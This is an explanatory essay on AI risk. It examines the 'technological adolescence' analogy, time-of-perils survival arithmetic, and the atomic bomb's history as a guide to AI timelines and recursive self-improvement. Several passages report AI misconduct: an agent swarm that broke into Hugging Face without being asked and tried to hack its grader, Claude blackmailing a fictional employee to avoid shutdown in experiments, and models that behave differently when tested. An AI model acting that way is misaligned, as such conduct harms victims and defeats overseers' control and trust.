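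Which horizon matters depends on how someone wants to use AI. A hospital that hands its prescriptions over to AI needs a success rate well above 80 percent, and it may have to wait years after the first impressive demonstrations. A criminal who uses AI to break into computer networks can profit even if nine in ten attempts fail. We expect children to become dangerous only as they become more competent in general, so we can leave a seven-year-old alone with a chemistry textbook because he can't do much with it. AI, by contrast, could become capable of serious harm in one field while still too unreliable to replace an office assistant.

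## Adolescence: a civilisation with more power than judgement

The childhood comparisons describe AI as immature. Other writers say the same of humanity, which they think gained the power to destroy itself before it had the judgement to handle that power. The two claims are easy to confuse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, begins *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by doubting whether our institutions are mature enough for AI, so the adolescent in his essay is humanity. But the title suggests that it is the technology, and Semafor summarised him as arguing that humanity must get through the technology's "adolescence" unscathed.

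The remedy depends on whether the adolescent is the machine or humanity. An adolescent machine is dangerous because of its own flaws, which its makers might fix with better training. But if humanity is the adolescent, even a flawless machine could bring disaster, because someone could order it to design a plague and it would obey.

### From Sagan to MacAskill

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the phrase "technological adolescence". In a 1978 magazine article, quoted in Reality Sandwich's *Techno-Adolescence and Type I Civilizations*, he wrote that a single message from space would show that a civilisation can survive this stage. His novel *Contact* (1985) imagines such a message. Its senders had avoided destroying themselves at least until they sent it, twenty-six years before it reached Earth, and Sagan describes whole populations taking this as a reason for hope.

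Sagan was thinking mainly of nuclear war. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he observed that humans became able to wipe themselves out and to travel to other planets within the same few centuries. He estimated that a random moment in the Earth's 4.5 billion years had less than one chance in ten million of falling in that period, which makes the period at most 450 years long.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, who don't know when it will go off but can hear it faintly ticking. The bomb stands for an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement, and the harm he feared was extinction. The analogy doesn't indicate how long the dangerous period would last. A sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but in Bostrom's analogy there is no adult and each child has their own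 trigger.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, dates the start of this period to the first atomic test in July 1945 and expects it to last no more than a few centuries. He is concerned with existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and permanent tyranny. He put the probability of such a catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. The largest risk was AI with goals that conflict with ours, at one in ten, while all natural risks together came to one in ten thousand. Ord's total was not unusual among people who study the subject. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100, according to Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*.

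Ord thought the period had to be short because no species can survive so much risk for long. At a risk of one in six per century, a civilisation has about an even chance of perishing within four centuries. This is a good reason to expect the period to end, but it could end in extinction.

William MacAskill, Ord's colleague, called humanity an imprudent teenager in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He had taken risks in his own youth, such as climbing buildings, and later thought this foolish because the thrill was not worth even a small chance of death. Like Ord, he thought in centuries, and he was as concerned about decisions that are hard to reverse as about extinction. A teenager who leaves school early may live with the result for sixty years, and a world government that fixed one set of values in place might bind humanity to them for much longer.

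A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would leave humanity about 700,000, according to RNZ's *What we owe to future generations* (2022), an interview with MacAskill. On the scale of an eighty-year life, humanity would now be twenty-four, already past its teens. If it instead survives for 500 million years, while the Earth remains habitable, it is now less than three weeks old on the same scale. Calling humanity adolescent is therefore a judgement that its power has outrun its wisdom, which needs evidence other than the age of the species.

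### Amodei's rite of passage

Amodei shortened the timescale from centuries to years. He begins with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes he had their answer, because he believes humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, separately or together, at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

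Amodei thinks such a system could be one or two years away and that there is a very strong chance of it within the next few. He bases these dates on a decade of steady improvement in AI, not on the analogy with adolescence. He also says that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and may be one or two years from building its successor without human help. In a 2024 essay, he also gave one to two years as the shortest possible wait, so his earliest date is now more than a year later than it was then. Both times, he said it could take much longer.

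To work out the harms, he imagines a national security adviser who learns that fifty million such geniuses will appear somewhere in about 2027, able to take ten mental steps for every one of ours. The adviser has five worries:

- The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own.
- They might follow orders, including those of terrorists.
- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
- They might trade peacefully and still put millions out of work or concentrate wealth in a few hands.
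- They might speed up science so much that society can't cope with the side effects, such as drastic changes to human biology.

The analogy with adolescence fits terrorism better than mass unemployment, which nothing about teenagers would predict. For terrorism, Amodei describes a specific way for power to grow faster than judgement. He argues that the people who could release a plague at present rarely want to, because the skill takes years of training and those who complete it tend to be disciplined and have a lot to lose. People who want to kill on that scale usually lack the skill. Even the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, tried to make biological weapons and failed. An AI that guided anyone through the process would give the ability to people who now have only the motive.

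This argument has a real mechanism, because it works just as well without the word "adolescence". It doesn't give a probability, which would require knowing how many people have the motive and how often AI's safeguards would fail. Amodei says that nothing in the essay is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", but he does say that an attack could kill millions and that AI could conceivably exterminate humanity.

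He calls the passage inevitable because he thinks nobody can prevent powerful AI. He argues that the method is simple, so if one company refused to build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to make them stop. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He hoped at most to keep advanced chips from autocracies, which would give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to proceed more carefully. He still rated humanity's odds as good.

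### The call to slow down

By June, Amodei was using a different analogy for the gap between power and judgement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. In this analogy, institutions are wise but slow, so they need time more than they need to mature.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a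 more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he set out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

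This partly reversed his position. He now thought necessary what he had called untenable eight months earlier, though he still opposed a halt. He also thought extra time had become more useful, and that another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Slowing down in 2023 to study the risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, he wrote, but current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

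The change weakens his claim that the passage is inevitable. A teenager can't postpone growing up, but if companies can postpone more powerful models by a year or two, people partly choose when the dangerous period comes and how long they have to prepare. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Amodei has not gone that far. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

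### The arithmetic of a dangerous period

Most people who use the adolescence analogy expect the danger to end, as adolescence does. Humanity's chance of long-term survival depends heavily on whether they are right. If the risk of extinction is one in six in every century, the probability of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 percent. If the risk is one in six this century and one in a thousand in each later century, the probability is 5/6 × (999/1000)⁹, or about 83 percent.

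The second case illustrates the *time of perils*, the hypothesis that extinction risk is high for a limited period and then falls permanently to a low level. The phrase comes from *Pale Blue Dot*. Ord holds a similar view, so he would not apply his one-in-six estimate to every future century. The constant-risk case shows what follows if nobody can give a reason for the risk to fall.

| Risk of extinction per century | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 100 centuries | Expected centuries survived | Centuries gained by removing this century's risk |
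|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 forever | 16% | About 1 in 80 million | 5 | 1 |
| 1 in 6 once, then 1 in 60 | 72% | 16% | 50 | 10 |
| 1 in 6 for three centuries, then 1 in 1,000 | 57% | 53% | 580 | 116 |
| 1 in 6 once, then 1 in 1,000 | 83% | 75% | 833 | 167 |

The last column underlies an argument by David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe that the risk is very high, and they take this to support their belief that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Thorstad extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and found that, under a range of assumptions, believing the risk is very high tends to weaken the case that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

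In the simplest version of the model, the risk is r in every century, and humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is five when r is one in six. Removing this century's risk raises the figure to 1/r, or six. The gain is only one century because the same risk returns in the next. The gain would be the same if r were one in a thousand, with the expected number rising from 999 to 1,000.

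This result changes in a time of perils, when the risk drops to a lower level q after this century. The gain is then r/q, which is 167 centuries in the last row of the table. The drop has to be large, since a tenfold fall leaves only a 16 percent chance of lasting a hundred centuries. It also has to come soon, because at a risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving twenty centuries to reach the safe period is under 3 percent.

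### Why would the risk fall?

Most reckless teenagers calm down, so the analogy makes a lasting fall in extinction risk seem natural. Thorstad objects that this is a strong empirical claim and that the analogy gives no argument for it. A civilisation that invented nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and powerful AI within about a century might invent something equally dangerous in the next. To lower its extinction risk from one in six to one in a thousand, it would have to reduce its present risks by a factor of 167 and keep every later invention under similar control.

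One reply is that a superintelligence could protect us. If its goals matched ours, it might detect an engineered plague before anyone released it, or prevent a nuclear war. The time of perils would then end soon after superintelligence arrived, so its length would depend mostly on the AI timeline. Amodei more modestly hopes that trustworthy AI could help people anticipate and prevent later problems, though he adds that this is not guaranteed.

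The superintelligence reply at least describes something that might cut the risk 167-fold within decades. But AI is also the largest risk on Ord's list, so humanity would have to survive that risk before it gained the protection. A superintelligence able to prevent every war and plague could also enforce a permanent tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. It would also have to remain trustworthy for hundreds of centuries.

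Others expect safety from settling space. If four self-sufficient settlements each faced an independent one-in-six risk of perishing each century, the chance of losing all four in the same century would be (1/6)⁴, or about one in 1,300. As long as one survived, its people could resettle the others. This would work well against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence could pursue people to Mars, so the risks would not be independent. Settlements that take centuries to build also wouldn't help with a danger that arrives in the next few years. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disputes Thorstad's treatment of settlement but starts from a similar worry, that dealing with risks one by one won't save humanity if new ones keep appearing. Humanity would therefore need something that changes the whole situation.

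The reply closest to the original analogy is that institutions will improve. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which a richer society spends more on safety, so risk rises at first and then falls. A commenter on the online version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that this result holds only if safety research reduces risk exponentially and does so fast enough. That may be true of only some dangers.

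Institutions also have trouble limiting what they can't observe. Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express published the objection that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but only in countries that admit them.

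### How a civilisation differs from a teenager

Teenagers become more prudent partly because their brains keep maturing into their twenties, whatever they decide to do. Civilisations have no known equivalent. In the United States, fewer than one in a hundred fifteen-year-olds die before they turn twenty-five, so using human adolescence as a reference class would give a risk far below Ord's one in six. Nobody in this debate uses it that way, and Ord reached his number by judging each danger separately.

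Teenagers are also surrounded by adults who have been through adolescence and can stop them from doing the most dangerous things. Sagan hoped that a message from space would give humanity some of the reassurance those adults provide, but astronomers have not received one. Even if one arrived, it would show only that survival is possible, not how likely it is, because civilisations that had destroyed themselves would not be sending messages.

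The lack of any sign of other civilisations is also hard to interpret, because most civilisations may destroy themselves, or life may be so rare that there are no others nearby. AI is a poor explanation, because machines that replaced their makers could still send signals or build things that astronomers would notice. Nobody has data from any of the "thousands of worlds" where Amodei imagines the same test taking place.

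The analogy also wrongly treats humanity as a single person. A reviewer in The Philosopher called a related image of MacAskill's, which treats all human lives as one long life, "only an allegory, not an argument". That image makes our duties to future people look like self-interest. The difference between a person and humanity matters for AI because a teenager who recognises a danger can stop, while companies and governments that all want to slow down may keep racing because each expects the others to race. Greater maturity might not help, since two prudent rivals who can't check each other's promises may race as hard as two reckless ones.

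### Critics on both sides

Some critics think the danger is largely imaginary. Amodei attributes to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, the view that AI has no more reason to go rogue than a robot vacuum cleaner, because developers train it to do what people ask. Amodei answers with experiments in which Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee who controlled its shutdown button. Critics of these experiments say that researchers set traps and then act surprised when the model falls into them. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. The Hugging Face attack supports him because nobody had designed it to provoke bad behaviour, although it did little damage.

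President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Sceptics of Amodei's motives answer that regulation often protects the companies that already lead. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Quartz had already read the January essay partly as a positioning statement. Amodei's interests are a good reason to want independent checks on his claims about Anthropic's models, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. Karpf himself thinks a race between unregulated companies could lead to the worst possible outcomes.

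People more worried than Amodei object to his picture of adulthood. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that a country of geniuses would immediately improve its own design and soon be far more capable, so the five risks describe only a brief stage. If he is right, powerful AI would not end humanity's adolescence, because superintelligence would follow almost at once. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Amodei about severity but expects a longer timeline, giving powerful AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

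Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic, on the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said that developers should assume they might be in a very dangerous situation unless they had sufficient evidence otherwise. By January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before he would support much more drastic action. Consistent with that position, he changed his mind about the pace of AI after the Hugging Face attack. But waiting for such evidence works only if a small disaster comes before a large one, and a model that recognises when people are testing it might not provide the warning. Mowshowitz's reply to the November essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely but did not explain how he would know.

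The disagreement about how long the dangerous period should last is now fairly precise. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so he wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

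Anthropic's first concrete offer was much smaller. For 14 days after training each new leading model, it would not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new offer, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement took off, for a total wait of twelve weeks. Amodei called the offer a first small step and an experiment, but in September he had hoped to gain an extra year or two.

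## From fission to the bomb, 1933 to 1945

Historians can date each step towards the atomic bomb, often to the day, so some people use its history to argue about when powerful AI will arrive, as a separate question from how much harm it might do. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, when the most eminent nuclear physicist in Britain regarded atomic power as a fantasy. The United States exploded the first bomb less than twelve years later.

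### What physicists expected

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because the experiments of the time used far more energy than they released. Physicists could break up nuclei by firing protons at them, but nearly every proton missed. Einstein later compared the method to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds.

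Szilard had just fled from Germany to London, where he read Rutherford's remarks in the newspaper. While out walking, he thought of a way round the problem. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would cause two more reactions, then four, and nobody would have to keep supplying energy. He didn't know which element would do this, and he wrongly suspected beryllium and then indium.

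Experts remained sceptical about releasing nuclear energy even as the discovery of fission approached. In 1936 Niels Bohr wrote that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the release of nuclear energy seemed. Even Szilard lost hope, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent on the chain reaction secret, to suggest withdrawing it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up a strange result. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch called fission. Enrico Fermi had split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realising it.

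Physicists did not yet know whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Fermi called this a remote possibility, and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said about 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. By the spring of 1939, teams in New York and Paris had measured two or more neutrons per fission. Bohr still doubted that anyone could make a bomb. He had worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and he thought that separating enough of it would require turning the whole United States into a factory.

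In a March 1940 memorandum to the British government, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of pure uranium-235. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than eighty times their estimate, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the bomb. A British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

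Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, using a large pile of graphite and uranium. The Nuclear Museum partly credits Szilard, who designed the uranium lattice and helped find and remove a boron impurity in the graphite. By July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos were arguing about how large the explosion would be. In a betting pool before the Trinity test on 16 July, Robert Oppenheimer guessed the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT and Edward Teller guessed 45,000. The bomb's yield was roughly 20,000 tons. Three weeks later Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on the German programme and was interned in England, at first refused to believe the news that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Japan.

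### Two lessons and their limits

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tells the story of September 1933 to colleagues who are sure that superhuman AI is impossible or very far away. In his telling, the release of nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, begins with the same two men and describes AI as now "at a similar stage". Hendrycks runs an AI safety research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran a company that supplied AI training data.

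People draw two lessons from this history. One is that experts' dismissal of a technology is weak evidence that it is far away. The other is that once scientists know the mechanism, building the technology can take less than seven years, as it did from the discovery of fission to the Trinity test.

The lesson about experts is sound but limited. An expert's dismissal is evidence that a technology is far off only if experts dismiss distant technologies more often than near ones. Rutherford dismissed atomic power in 1933, twelve years before the bomb, and Bohr sounded no more hopeful in 1936, nine years before it. Rutherford was also right about the method he knew, since nobody ever got useful power by firing protons at nuclei as he did. A researcher who says that language models will never do a scientist's job could likewise be right about language models but wrong about AI.

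But people remember Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power because he was wrong. Physicists also correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines and two chemists' 1989 claim to have produced fusion in a jar at room temperature, but people rarely cite those cases when discussing forecasting. Even if an expert's dismissal is weak evidence that AI is far away, concluding that AI is near would require positive evidence, such as a working mechanism.

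Russell's "less than a day" also leaves out the hard part, which was finding an element that would make the mechanism work. Szilard had the idea for a mechanism in 1933 but no such element, and five years later he was ready to give up. How long the bomb took depends on which event is treated as the start.

| Starting event | Date | Time to Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea of a chain reaction | September 1933 | 11 years 10 months |
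| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum | March 1940 | 5 years 4 months |
| Chicago reactor | December 1942 | 2 years 7 months |

For AI the choice is harder, because nobody agrees on what corresponds to fission. One candidate is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in June 2017. Adding six years and seven months gives January 2024. Another is the discovery that models improve predictably with computation, which OpenAI researchers published in January 2020. That gives August 2026. Both dates passed without powerful AI. A third possible starting point is 2026, when outsiders first measured AI substantially speeding up AI research, which gives 2033. *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't say which stage of the nuclear story AI resembles, so its comparison is compatible with almost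 any date.

The interval also depended on money and war. Hendrycks and his co-authors put the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, at 0.4 percent of American output, which a government at war could spend without expecting a return. They note that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade, so AI does not lack money. But money produced a bomb quickly because physicists had already worked out roughly what to build.

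### What early warning was worth

The nuclear case may be a guide to how much use people can make of advance notice, as well as to how fast AI could arrive. Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to check his reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology years ahead and acting successfully to reduce the danger. Her 72-page study draws on primary and secondary sources and on interviews.

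According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's conclusions, Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the war with Germany. He was less successful in acting on these predictions. He patented the chain reaction in secret in 1934, eleven years before the bomb. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how this was meant to help, since a patent usually makes an invention more public. She could not establish whether Szilard wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither.

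Szilard had more success when he asked other physicists not to publish. Several held back sensitive results until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris declined to withhold a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. Grace concluded that this paper led several countries to start weapons programmes. She thought Szilard had probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it fell far behind for other reasons.

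Szilard's best-known intervention was persuading Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. The letter did lead to a committee on uranium, but Grace found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme. So Szilard, who had the longest warning, changed the date of the bomb very little.

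Toby Ord's 2022 case study also covers the years before Trinity but pays more attention to secrecy inside the project. Ord documents how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He therefore rejects the plan to leave AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak, rival teams would stay close behind, and the leading team would have very little time for safety. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews Ord's study alongside 42 other works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history.

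The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Trinity. In November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, the lead in AI is shorter than the one the United States had in 1945.

### Criticality

Physicists describe a chain reaction by k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The critical point is k = 1, above which the reaction grows and below which it dies out. If k is 1.01, a thousand generations multiply the reaction by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If k is 0.99, the reaction shrinks to about one part in 23,000 of its original size. In a bomb, k is closer to 2 and each generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so eighty doublings, enough to split half a kilogram of uranium, take less than a millionth of a second.

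Recursive self-improvement has a similar structure. Each improvement in AI could make AI better at research, leading to a further improvement k times as large. If people make models 10 percent better at research and k is 0.5, those models add another 5 percent, their successors add 2.5 percent, and the total approaches 20 percent. If k is 1.1, the gains are 10 percent, 11 percent, 12.1 percent and so on, and AI keeps accelerating without further help from people. This gives the analogy a mechanism, but whether k is above 1 is a separate, factual question.

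A loop with k below 1 can still greatly amplify its input. Experimenters often place a steady source of neutrons beside a pile that is not yet critical. The number of neutrons then settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the source alone would produce, which is twice as many at k = 0.5 and ten times at k = 0.9. In AI, human researchers are the steady source. If k were 0.5, they and their models together would make progress twice as fast as people alone, but the pace would stay there, so a doubled pace does not show that AI research is about to enter runaway growth.

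The comparison is loose in several ways. Physicists can measure the k of a pile, which depends on its materials and shape, whereas the k of AI research would change with every model, rising as AI takes over more of the work and falling as the easy discoveries run out. Neutrons also need nothing but uranium, while AI research needs chips, electricity and time for experiments. Finally, slow steps in research can limit the gain from speeding up others. Kwa, who has analysed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, considers the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work takes half of a researcher's time, even instant and free coding can at most double the output.

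In his November essay, Amodei likened a compulsory waiting period between models to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next, with a qualified agency able to extend it. But a control rod lowers k by absorbing neutrons, while a waiting period only makes each generation longer. If k were 1.01, a thousand generations would still multiply the reaction 21,000-fold, though it would take longer. A waiting period is more like the small share of neutrons, under 1 percent, that uranium gives off seconds late. Without that delay, a reactor would respond too quickly for anyone to control it.

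### Evidence on AI speeding up AI research

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated the data to plausibly near-complete automation by the end of 2027. But the index doesn't measure the pace of progress, which could still depend on the work people do even if Claude led most of the rest.

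Anthropic's estimates of the pace rose gradually during the autumn. In August it said in a public document that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be above two. In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on testing and safety that accompanies a new model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 but did not claim a sustained doubling. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, later gave 1.7.

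Staff from METR, an outside organization, then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen people and examining test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

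METR was confident that the companies' usual method, a faster increase in training computation, did not explain the current acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain how long it had lasted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. It adds that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

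There are three reasons for caution about the doubling itself. First, it applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much. Second, the estimate depends on the choice of data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. One explanation for that gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Third, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR takes no payment from AI companies, only free use of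 their models, but readers have to trust its judgement on the central point.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR, though not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already met the threshold.

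On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a system card dated the day before, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

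The result surprised specialists. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This example fits the lesson about experts better than Rutherford's does, because these specialists take fast progress seriously and still guessed too low.

What the doubling implies about k is less clear. In the simple model with a steady human source, a doubled pace corresponds to k = 0.5. If AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2, and AI's contribution corresponds to k = 0.4. Either way, the loop is well below critical. The important question is whether k is rising. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it was not confident.

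Fermi's team in Chicago used a graph to predict when their pile would become critical. As they added layers, they plotted a quantity based on the inverse of the neutron count, which would reach zero at criticality. The points fell close enough to a straight line for the team to predict the right layer in advance. The same method can be applied to the pace of AI research. The inverse of that pace was 1 in October 2025 and 0.5 a year later, a speed-up of 2, so a straight line reaches zero in October 2027. That is close to the extrapolation, which both Cotra and Mowshowitz call naive, that puts superintelligence or full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But if the true speed-up is 1.3, the line reaches zero in early 2030, and if it is 3, in the spring of 2027. The AI estimate also rests on only two points, whereas Fermi had dozens of similar layers to measure, and there is no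 reason to think that the next year of research will resemble the last.

### Why fusion took longer

The most serious objection to using the bomb to estimate AI timelines is that people chose the example because it was fast. Fusion power also had a known mechanism, yet no fusion plant sells electricity today. By 1939 Hans Bethe had explained how stars get their energy by fusing light nuclei into heavier ones, and physicists were trying to build fusion reactors by the early 1950s. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released.

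The optimists about fusion were wrong, and their confidence was as poor a guide to how far off fusion power was as Rutherford's doubt had been for fission. Yet from the 1960s to the 1990s, the standard measure of fusion performance, which combines the density, temperature and confinement time of the hot gas, doubled about every two years. Anyone who had used that trend to predict when fusion power stations would arrive would have been wrong, even though performance kept improving as predicted.

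Fusion also shows that the difficulty of developing a technology depends as much on the goal as on the mechanism. American physicists found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb in early 1951 and tested one in November 1952, less than two years later. The bomb had to release the energy only once, whereas a power station has to hold gas at a hundred million degrees steady for months, and each improvement in the machines exposed new ways for the gas to escape. Fission was easier because neutrons can enter a nucleus without any heating. Once physicists knew roughly how much uranium-235 or plutonium they needed, most of the remaining work was engineering on a vast scale.

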